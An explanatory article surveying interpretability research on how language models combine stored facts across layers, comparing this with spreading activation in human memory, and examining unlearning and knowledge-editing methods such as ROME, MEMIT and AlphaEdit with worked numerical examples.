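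The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by setting groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features mostly unchanged, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made the model answer with something other than a capital.

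In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so the later layers must have been using the representation of the state. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger activation.

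This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, but the step need not involve a link from Texas to Austin labelled "capital". Austin could get the highest score because the Texas features and the capital-naming features both raise it, as in the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B. That would also explain why California leads to Sacramento.

The Dallas example is also a hand-picked success. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method takes the attention weights from the original model as given, so it doesn't explain why the attention heads move information about Texas to the end of the prompt.

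### When the bridge comes too late

*Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, looked for bridge entities in a much larger set of questions. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built about 82,000 such prompts and tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families. To remove shortcuts, they discarded a prompt if the model still gave the right answer when "the performer of" was left out, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

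The activations were read with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a different prompt asking for a description. The model then describes whatever the vector represents. Given the vector at "Imagine", the models named the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases. The bridge entity usually appeared in early layers, and the answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, for example, bridge entities first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, and answers at layer 16.9.

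This order suggests a weakness that a knowledge graph doesn't have. A program searching a knowledge graph can use the link from John Lennon to Yoko Ono at any point in its search. In a transformer, the vector passes through each layer only once. If the layers that store information about Lennon's marriage come before the layer where the vector first represents Lennon, the vector has already passed them.

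Biran and colleagues tested this on prompts where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there, so that the vector passed through the layers in between again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token they patched.

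In those percentages, a failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, and some may produce the right answer by luck. So a repair often exists, but lateness may not have caused all these failures. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, sometimes by a small margin.

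A simple way round the problem is for the model to write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" first, so that his name becomes part of the text and passes through every layer. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching if the only goal is a correct answer. Their results concern what a model can do within a single pass, before it writes anything.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

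With longer chains, the answer can become readable before the bridge entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions that need up to four facts. On two-step questions, Llama 3 8B showed the expected order, with the bridge entity becoming readable at the subject around layer 4.6 on average and the answer at the end of the prompt around layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer became readable around layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

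A model that followed links one at a time could not reach the last entity in a chain before the first intermediate one. Liu and colleagues propose instead that early layers use clues from the whole question to recall many possibly relevant entities at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, the step-by-step order seen on shorter questions would be the most common pattern of recall, but the model would not have to follow it.

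The evidence against step-by-step recall is narrower than this proposal. Liu and colleagues tested only one other model, GPT-J, and it didn't show the same reversal. On four-step questions, its first bridge entity appeared around layer 5.4 and the answer around layer 9.5. Llama 3's early answers may also contribute little to its final ones. Corrupting its early activations at the end of the prompt had a much smaller effect than corrupting those at the subject. In GPT-J, where the answers appeared later, the early activations at the end of the prompt mattered more.

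### Why two known facts may not combine

Researchers rarely know which questions appeared in a large model's training text. A small model trained from scratch on invented facts avoids this problem and allows a stricter test of the comparison with a graph. If a graph links A to B and B to C, a path from A to C exists automatically.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of such facts and on two-step questions built from only some of them. The model learned every fact. It answered new two-step questions correctly if it had practised both underlying facts in other two-step questions. With more training, it also improved on questions where it had practised only the second fact in this way. When it had not practised the second fact in two-step questions, its accuracy stayed near chance, although it could state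 that fact when asked directly.

The researchers attribute this failure to how the layers divide the work. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into an output. For a two-step question, the lower layers find B and the upper layers must then look up C, which they learn to do only for facts that appeared as second steps in training. Consistent with this account, a linear map could almost perfectly reproduce what the upper layers did with single facts, but not what they did with two-step questions.

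Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers use the same parameters as the lower four, so the model passed its activations through the same layers twice. It now answered every type of two-step question, including those it had failed before. Knowledge used for the first step was available again for the second, as it is in a graph. This supports the explanation of Biran and colleagues under much better controlled conditions, though in a tiny model with artificial data.

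Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found another obstacle to linking facts. Training on "A leads to B" teaches a model to produce B as an output, while training on "B leads to C" teaches it to use B as an input. Nothing in these examples requires the model to treat the output B and the input B as the same thing. The researchers took the vector that a small model computed just before it output B and inserted it where B would normally appear as an input, but the model could not continue to C.

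To fix this, they added training examples, called an identity bridge, in which the model receives B and has to output B. Small models then answered almost all two-step questions correctly in the simplest setting, where each subject had only one possible path, even though they had seen no two-step questions in training. Accuracy fell as the number of paths per subject increased to nine.

It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned to walk from A to B to C. The mathematics points to something else. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which every input token adds a fixed score to every possible output, and the output with the highest total wins. In an invented example, the scores might look like this:

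| Input token | Added to B | Added to C | Added to other possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First relation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second relation | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Given A and the first relation, the total is 5 for B and 1 for C, so the model outputs B. Adding the second relation raises C to 6, while B stays at 5 and the other answers have 5, so the model outputs C. It never uses B as an intermediate step. The 1 point that A gives directly to C decides the result, although no training example paired A with C.

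The identity bridge's extra examples and the facts about B together teach the model to favour both B and C when given B. Training also tends to find solutions in which different inputs share the same structure. Because the model already favours B when given A, it comes to favour C as well. Lin and colleagues proved that this happens in the simplest version of their one-layer model, and that without the identity bridge, input A gives the right answer no advantage. A standard GPT-2 architecture had a similar pattern of scores. When they used smaller starting values for the parameters or penalised large ones, the vector for A and the first relation moved closer to the vector for B, and accuracy on the harder versions improved. Those models may have learned something more like a real intermediate step.

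Lin and colleagues also looked for direct associations in larger pretrained models, which can already repeat a word and so may not need a separate identity bridge. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, such as who wrote a novel and where that author was born. They then gave the models an odd prompt that left out the author and said the novel "was born in the city of". The probability of the author's birthplace was higher after fine-tuning, most clearly when the model had learned to answer the full two-step question correctly.

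This fits a direct association between the novel and the city. But a novel has no birthplace, so a model might also fill in the missing author when it processes the prompt, which would bring back the intermediate step. If the novel does have its own association with the city, that association could survive an edit that corrects the author's birthplace in the model.

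## Does activation spread through a model as it is said to spread in human memory?

A model that associates a novel directly with its author's birthplace resembles a person who is reminded of one idea by another. The best-known explanation of how this happens in people is spreading activation, the theory that an active concept partly activates the concepts linked to it. Some researchers have looked for signs of the same process in language models' predictions and computations. Others have used the theory to explain why a model still reveals knowledge after someone has tried to remove it.

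### From a computer program to a theory of memory

The theory of spreading activation began as a computer program that Ross Quillian wrote in the 1960s. The program stored the meanings of words as a network of nodes and compared two words by searching outwards from both at once. According to notes at CogSci Summaries, it labelled each node it reached with the word the search had started from and the node it had just come from. When the two searches met, the program followed the labels back to both words and printed a sentence connecting them. For "plant" and "live", one result was "A plant is a live structure".

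Quillian mainly wanted to show how to build such a memory into a computer. In *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975), Collins and Loftus added assumptions that let the theory explain the results of experiments on people, including how quickly they judged whether something belongs to a category.

Much of the evidence for spreading activation in human memory comes from semantic priming. In a typical experiment, a person sees a word (the prime), then a second string of letters, and has to decide quickly whether it is a word. People recognise "tiger" faster after "lion" than after "radio". According to the theory, reading "lion" activates its node, and some of the activation travels along a link to "tiger", which is then already partly active when the word appears.

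Similarity could explain this result just as well. Lions and tigers share many features, so reading "lion" might activate part of the representation of "tiger" without activation spreading between them. A stricter test uses pairs such as "lion" and "stripes", which are related mainly through "tiger". If reading "lion" speeds up responses to "stripes", activation has probably passed through "tiger". Balota and Lorch found this effect in 1986 when people read the second word aloud, but not when they judged whether it was a word. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found it in word judgements too.

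### Sharing activation among links

ACT-R, a theory of the mind that John Anderson developed as a set of equations and a working program, makes spreading activation precise. Anderson (1983) described long-term memory as a network in which the concepts a person is currently thinking about send out activation. The more paths lead out of a concept, the less activation each one carries and the longer retrieval takes. In ACT-R, the activation of a fact i is

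A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

B_i is the fact's base level, which is higher for facts a person has used often or recently. The sum runs over the cues j, such as the words of a question. W_j is the attention given to a cue, and S_ji is the strength of the link from the cue to the fact. S is a constant, and fan_j is the number of facts linked to the cue.

Suppose there is one cue, with S = 2, W = 1 and B = 0. If the cue has 2 links, the fact's activation A is 2 − ln 2 = 1.31. If it has 8 links, A is 2 − ln 8 = −0.08. In ACT-R, retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A), so retrieval takes four times as long with 8 links as with 2. When several cues share a person's attention, W is smaller and so is the difference. With W = 1/3, retrieval takes about 1.6 times as long with 8 links as with 2.

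After memorising sentences such as "The hippie is in the park", people take longer to recognise a sentence if they have learned more facts about its person or place. Psychologists call this the fan effect. In *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, Fisher, Fegley and colleagues note that spreading-activation theory fits such data well when each concept has one to four links, but that little is known about its predictions at realistic scales.

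### Related words in a model's predictions

Several studies have looked for something like priming in language models. *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2021) compared models with recordings of the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word. The N400 is weaker when context makes the word easier to process, and some researchers attribute part of this effect to spreading activation.

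In the recordings, 44 people had read sentences such as "It's hard to admit when one is", which ended in "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". The average response grew stronger in that order. Michaelov and colleagues calculated each model's surprisal, −log P(word | preceding words), which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. Predictions based on GPT-2's surprisal reproduced the order of all four kinds of ending. Predictions from a recurrent network, an older type of model, didn't separate endings like "incorrect" from endings like "lonely".

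They then measured how similar each final word was to the words before it, using each model's own initial token vectors. The correlation between similarity and surprisal was −0.480 for GPT-2 and −0.200 for the recurrent network, so GPT-2 favoured related words more strongly. Michaelov and colleagues suggest this is because a transformer has direct access to every earlier word, so each one could independently raise the probability of related words, whereas a recurrent network has to compress all the earlier words into a single running state.

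The two models also differed in other ways. For example, GPT-2 was trained on about ten times as much text. This kind of correlation is unsurprising in any good predictor, because sensible sentences tend to contain related words.

Words that are wrong but related to the expected word make a better test. In "Meg will go to the park to walk her", the expected word is "dog". Neither "tail" nor "tyre" makes sense, but people process "tail" more easily. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, ran sentences from three such experiments through eight transformers. With sentences like this one, all eight models gave the related words higher probabilities on average than the unrelated ones, and seven of the eight did so with a second set.

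Michaelov and Bergen conclude that a system built only to predict words can produce the effect, so psychologists don't need to assume a separate associative mechanism in people to explain it. The same reasoning weakens the case for spreading activation in models, because a preference for related words isn't enough to show what produced it. Spreading activation is still possible, since training a model to predict words could have given it an associative mechanism for doing so.

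### A partial fan effect

The fan effect is a more distinctive prediction: the more links a concept has, the harder recall should be. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave six models lists containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. They used human ratings of how typical each bird is as a stand-in for fan, or number of links, reasoning that a typical bird shares features with many others.

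For birds that were not on the list, Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability if the bird was typical, such as a robin, than if it was unusual. This matches the human pattern. GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed no significant effect. For birds that were on the list, Mistral and SOLAR did not show this effect, and Mistral tended to be more confident about typical birds.

People show the fan effect for both kinds of question. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can find a bird listed in the prompt with near certainty, which leaves little uncertainty for the fan effect to act on. If so, the model can retrieve facts from its prompt without competition between links.

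### Networks built from a model's answers

Some studies use spreading activation, but the researchers run it on a network outside the model. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) measures bias in people and language models with networks of associated words. A program activates a node such as "woman" or "man", passes activation along the links for a set number of steps, and records how much reaches other words. Like a knowledge graph built from a model's answers, the result doesn't show how the model produced its answers.

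Kinney's *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times* (2025) had two versions of Google's Gemini write out relations between 4,988 words, then assembled these into 32 networks using different settings. For every network, people recognised a word faster when fewer links separated it from the prime. This is useful evidence about people and the relations between words, but not about Gemini's internals.

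In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 nouns to test how well the associations of eight models reflect their activations. In one task, the models chose which two of 16 nouns were most closely related to a given noun. In the other, free association, they gave five words they associated with a noun. The researchers used the answers to calculate how similar each pair of nouns was, then compared this with the similarity of the nouns' vectors inside the model.

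The average correlation was 0.43 for the forced choices but only 0.18 for free association, the task psychologists commonly use to build networks for studying spreading activation. Word vectors from FastText, an unrelated and much older system, did slightly better than free association, at 0.20. The free-association correlation may be low partly because the answers vary so widely that two nouns seldom share many. Schiekiera and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Even a perfect match would show only that similar words have similar vectors, not that one word activates another.

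### Activating a category

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, asked models to list as many animals as they could. Like people given this task, the models named a cluster of related animals, such as farm animals, before switching to another.

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an intermediate activation makes a model more likely to output. The researchers applied it to four models with two to nine billion parameters to see what was active before each word. Before a model switched to sea animals, the word "water" became more active, although it wasn't part of the list. Models were also more likely to switch when fewer of the 25 most active words were unmentioned animals from the current category.

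Leckie and colleagues then added the vector for a category word to the residual stream while the model was partway through another cluster. In Gemma-2-9B, the next animal came from the target category up to 45% of the time, and up to 68% of the time when they instead added an average of the vectors for the animals themselves. Activating a concept can therefore make a model name things related to it, as the theory predicts.

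But overlap between vectors could produce this too. Each vector makes the model more likely to say a particular word. If the vectors for "water" and "shark" point in similar directions, adding one also adds some of the other, so activation doesn't have to spread from one to the other. The category vectors worked best in the middle or later-middle layers of most models, while the animal vectors usually grew more effective up to the last layers tested. This may be because later layers convert a category into an animal, or because a category vector added very late makes the model say the category word instead of naming an animal.

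### How to tell spreading from similarity

Suppose a, b and c are vectors of length 1 for "lion", "tiger" and "stripes", and a researcher measures how active each concept is by taking its vector's dot product with the residual stream. If a · b = 0.6 and a · c = 0, adding a to the stream immediately raises the measurement for "tiger" by 0.6 and leaves "stripes" unchanged. The measurement for "tiger" rises only because its vector overlaps with the one for "lion". If "stripes" then rises in a later layer, some component must have detected one concept and written another to the stream.

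To show that the activation went through "tiger", the researcher would have to suppress "tiger" in the layers in between and find that "stripes" no longer rises. If "stripes" still rises, the model has a direct association between lions and stripes. The test works best with concepts whose vectors hardly overlap, because suppressing "tiger" would otherwise also remove part of "lion".

The rise should also occur when the prompt doesn't require the model to represent tigers, because the theory describes an automatic process. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues traced meets the other conditions fairly well, but their prompt asked about the state containing Dallas, so the model needed Texas to answer. ACT-R would also predict that a concept with many links passes less activation along each. None of these experiments tests all of these predictions together.

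### Where the analogy breaks

In the theory, "tiger" is a permanent node that is sometimes active. A transformer has only temporary vectors moving through its layers, and several token positions can represent a tiger at the same time. Activation can also return to the node where it started, but a vector can't go back to an earlier layer, so a model can identify a bridge entity too late to use it.

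Attention also differs from a link between concepts, which has the same strength whatever the person is reading. An attention head computes its weights from the text each time, so it may take a lot of information from "lion" in one sentence and almost none in another. Attention does resemble ACT-R in one way, because a head's weights add up to 1, much as a person's cues share a limited amount of attention. However, the head divides its attention among tokens in the text, not among facts in memory. Neurons in an MLP layer don't share a fixed total, since each one responds to its input regardless of how many others do.

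Finally, nothing in a transformer decays with time. Priming in people fades, and ACT-R lowers a fact's base level as time passes. A model that stops for an hour in the middle of a text continues from the same activations. Earlier words can lose influence as a text grows longer because the model gives them less attention, but their activations don't weaken. Recalling a fact doesn't strengthen it either, because ordinary use doesn't change the parameters.

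### Predicting what survives unlearning

The analogy's main practical use has been in research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025), a revised version of a paper first called *The Limits of Obliviate*, starts from the idea that a fact with many associations should be hard to forget because related concepts can reactivate it. The paper calls this entanglement and measures connections within the subject that the model is supposed to forget. Other unlearning research usually uses the word for parameters or representations shared between knowledge to be removed and knowledge to be kept.

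They built one graph for the Harry Potter books and another for US senators between 2000 and 2010. Two entities are linked if they occur together in a chapter of the books or in Wikipedia's articles on the senators. The graphs therefore describe the source texts, not the inside of any model. The main measure of a prompt's entanglement is

score = Σ_n freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

The sum is over the entities n in the prompt, where freq(n) is how often the prompt mentions the entity and hops(n) is the number of links between it and the nearest of a chosen set of central entities. If a prompt mentions three characters once each, and they are zero, one and two links from the nearest central entity, it scores 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 = 2.57. Each extra link reduces an entity's contribution by only 15%, so the score depends heavily on how many entities the prompt mentions.

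It also leaves out the fan effect. Under ACT-R's equations, the more links an entity has, the less activation each link carries. An average entity has about 55 links in the Harry Potter graph and 69 in the senators graph, far more than in the experiments ACT-R explains well. The prediction that well-connected facts are easier to recall comes from the looser idea that they can be reached by many routes.

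Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters before and after two kinds of unlearning. One, known as WHP after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to replace specific continuations with generic ones. The other, GA+KL, minimises

−L_forget + 0.1 × KL_retain

L_forget is the model's error on the forget set, the text whose content the model should lose. The minus sign makes training increase that error, which is called gradient ascent. KL_retain measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones on the retain set, the text whose content the model should keep.

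Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores produced more correct recall, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative for both subjects in all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning the models were slightly less likely to recall the best-connected facts than the others.

Shah and colleagues attribute the change of sign to how each method affects the model. WHP changes the output but leaves the underlying associations in place, so well-connected facts remain easier to recall. GA+KL damages the parameters behind the facts. A well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so training against those facts damages it repeatedly, while an isolated fact is mostly affected by its own examples.

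This explanation is plausible, but the study measured outputs, not parameters. Central characters presumably appear in more of the forget set, so gradient ascent may train against them more often. That would reverse the correlation even if no two facts shared any parameters.

To test whether the score affects recall, the researchers edited prompts to raise or lower it while trying to preserve the prompts' meaning. Under WHP, raising the score increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69, and lowering it reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12. The effects were reversed under GA+KL, where raising the score reduced recall from 0.13 to 0.04 and lowering it increased recall from 0.37 to 0.62.

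These effects are large, but the edits also changed how much information the prompts contained. The GA+KL figures are also hard to reconcile with the negative correlation, which would suggest lower recall for high-scoring prompts. Before editing, the high-scoring prompts had a recall of 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the low-scoring ones.

Shah and colleagues also trained predictors to estimate, before unlearning, which prompts would still produce correct answers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen prompt that produced a correct answer above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best predictor reached 0.834 on prompts it had not been trained on. Its inputs included the unlearning method, model size and subject, and the data included answers from models that had not undergone unlearning. Part of its success must therefore come from information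 about which models had been changed and how. Three other graph measures, each correlated above 0.97 with the main score, achieved only about 0.51 on their own.

A developer would want such a forecast for a subject on which nobody has yet tried unlearning. A simpler predictor, trained on one subject and tested on the other, had an AUC of 0.69 for the senators and 0.65 for Harry Potter. Both subjects are also organised around named people, which makes them much easier to turn into a graph than virology would be.

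## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to edit it?

A theory of how a model stores knowledge could predict which facts survive unlearning and also tell engineers which parameters to change. Several knowledge-editing methods rely on this second idea. Their developers use causal tracing to find the layers that matter for recalling facts, then rewrite parameters in those layers. The edits often work very well, but the tracing result for a particular fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

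### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) together with causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP layer. W turns the activations of the layer's neurons into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which a key k is the whole list of neuron activations and the matching value is the output Wk. In the earlier key-value picture, a key was the vector of a single neuron.

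Moving France's capital to Lyon takes three steps:

1. Find a key k for France. The model reads "France" after each of 50 short random texts, and k is the average list of neuron activations at the name's last token.
2. Find a value v for the new answer. An automatic search looks for a vector that makes the model answer "Lyon" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "France is a" close to the original ones.
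3. Replace W with a matrix W′ for which W′k = v.

Many matrices satisfy the last condition, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs everything else in the layer. Suppose the columns of a matrix K are the other keys and the columns of V are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, meaning the one with the smallest squared error. This implies that

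WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

ROME looks for the matrix with the smallest squared error on the same pairs among those that satisfy W′k = v. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for such problems, give

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition W′k = v then determines Λ, and the result is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

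The vector v − Wk is the correction that the layer's output needs for France. The rest of the added term determines how much of this correction applies to each key, and all of it applies to k. C summarises how large the other keys' components tend to be in each direction, so the edit relies mostly on directions where those components are small. The real keys from training aren't available, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text.

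A made-up layer with two neurons illustrates the arithmetic. It outputs two numbers, the first for how strongly it pushes towards "Paris" and the second for "Lyon". W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and France's key is k = (1, 1), so Wk = (1, 0) and the layer favours Paris. The new value is v = (0, 1), which favours Lyon. The layer's other keys are (1, 0) for one subject and (0, 1) for four others, so C has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4).

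Then C⁻¹k = (1, 0.25), and its dot product with k is 1.25. Dividing C⁻¹k by 1.25 gives (0.8, 0.2). The correction is (−1, 1), so W′ has the rows (0.2, −0.2) and (0.8, 0.2), and W′k = (0, 1) as required. For the four subjects at (0, 1), the output moves only slightly, from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 0.2). For the subject at (1, 0), it moves from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), so the edit also changes this subject's answer to Lyon. The total squared change over the five keys is 1.6, compared with 2.5 if the edit had used both directions equally. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it has far more room to keep subjects apart.

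Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements from their CounterFact dataset into GPT-2 XL. After editing, the false answer was more likely than the true one in nearly all of 7,500 cases, and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%.

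### Thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time and breaks down when many edits follow one another. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, writes a whole batch of facts and divides the work between several layers. In each layer, the change is

W′ − W = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the corrections they need, and C₀ is a scaled version of C. MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, whereas ROME requires an exact fit to each new fact.

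MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which tracing had pointed to. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8 and calculates the difference between that and the current vector. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT must recalculate the activations after editing each layer, because each edit changes what later layers receive. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the right answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, compared with 21.0% after the same edits with ROME.

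Damage can still build up when one batch follows another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect other facts by restricting which keys an edit can respond to. Before adding a change Δ to W, they multiply it by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect. It follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for those keys stays the same. In the two-neuron example, protecting the four subjects at (0, 1) means that the edit can respond only to the first number in a key. Leaving aside a penalty on large changes, W′ then has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). France still gets Lyon, and the four protected subjects don't change at all, but the unprotected subject at (1, 0) now gets Lyon as strongly as France does. Protecting all five would leave no direction for the edit to use.

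In practice, Fang and colleagues take K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as safe to edit if those keys have almost no component along it, so the protection is approximate. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its score for leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. *KLOD* (2026) reports that it deteriorated badly on Qwen2.5-7B over 3,000 successive edits.

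### The argument from successful edits

Meng and colleagues saw ROME partly as a test of their tracing results. They applied it at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the subject's last token. Edits there carried over to reworded prompts most reliably around layer 18, close to where the MLP trace had peaked, around layer 17. They concluded that the MLP layers identified by tracing store the facts.

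On average, facts have their strongest trace in the middle layers, and edits also work best there. These averages don't establish whether a fact whose trace is strongest in other layers needs to be edited there instead.

The method itself is also a reason for caution, because its second step searches for any vector that later layers will turn into "Lyon", regardless of where "Paris" was coming from. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If they are right, a fact's own trace shouldn't matter much for choosing among those layers.

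### Tracing against editing, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, from the first to the last, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each one. They judged success mainly by how much the false answer's probability rose. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should have been easier to edit there.

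At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Information given to the regression | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
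| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

Much, and perhaps most, of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer, where edits worked poorly, and all the others, where they worked well. Uniformly high scores also leave little variation for a trace to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on reworded prompts and damage to facts about similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset or another way of locating facts.

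### Four altered editing tasks

Inserting a false answer may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, since tracing is used to find what restores the true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four tasks that resemble tracing more closely. Their example uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", for which the true answer is "Spain".

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
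|---|---|---|
| Original task | Normal | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more likely despite the noise |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning on all five tasks. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Adding the tracing effect never raised the share explained by more than 3.2 percentage points.

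Fact forcing was the only task that showed some link between tracing results and editing success. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3% more of the variation in success, roughly twice as much as in the other tasks. The relationship was statistically clear, but Hase and colleagues recommend ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer. They attribute the link to the noisy prompt, because the other tasks had the same kinds of target without the noise. Fact forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about scrambled names. Fact erasure is closer to what developers want from unlearning, and traces were no more useful for erasing a fact than for inserting a false answer.

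### How an edit can work away from the stored fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a mechanism that could make this possible. An MLP layer in a GPT-2 model has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many differences in neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output, though some of them still distinguish one subject from another. The layer can also write to dormant directions in the residual stream, which hardly vary in normal use but would change the answer if activated. A small intervention can connect these differences in neuron activity to a dormant direction, so that they affect the model's answer.

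The researchers illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. The first unit holds the input but has an output weight of 0, the second is always 0 but has a weight of 2, and the third holds the input and has a weight of 1. For an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose someone patches in activity from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 3, even though it looks as though the patch has replaced the stored input.

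Something similar happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one chosen direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching all of that layer's neuron activity had a negligible effect, even though it should transfer at least as much information about the city. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's normal output, patching it stopped working almost completely. They also showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble these single-direction patches.

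This is good evidence that ROME can succeed in a layer that isn't supplying the fact. It doesn't prove that those layers hold none of the fact, because a layer that supplies a tenth of the answer would also have little effect when patched alone. The close resemblance was also limited to layers 20 to 35, above the region where tracing peaks. The researchers also point out that an edit can legitimately use a dormant direction, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

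A related explanation is that any one of several layers can produce the whole change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, examined how MEMIT spreads its correction across layers. They inserted each layer's new output directly, without changing any parameters, and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. With only its share of MEMIT's correction, the earliest of the chosen layers raised the probability by less than 0.1 on its own. When they calculated a separate correction for each layer, each one raised it by close to 1. This held for Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

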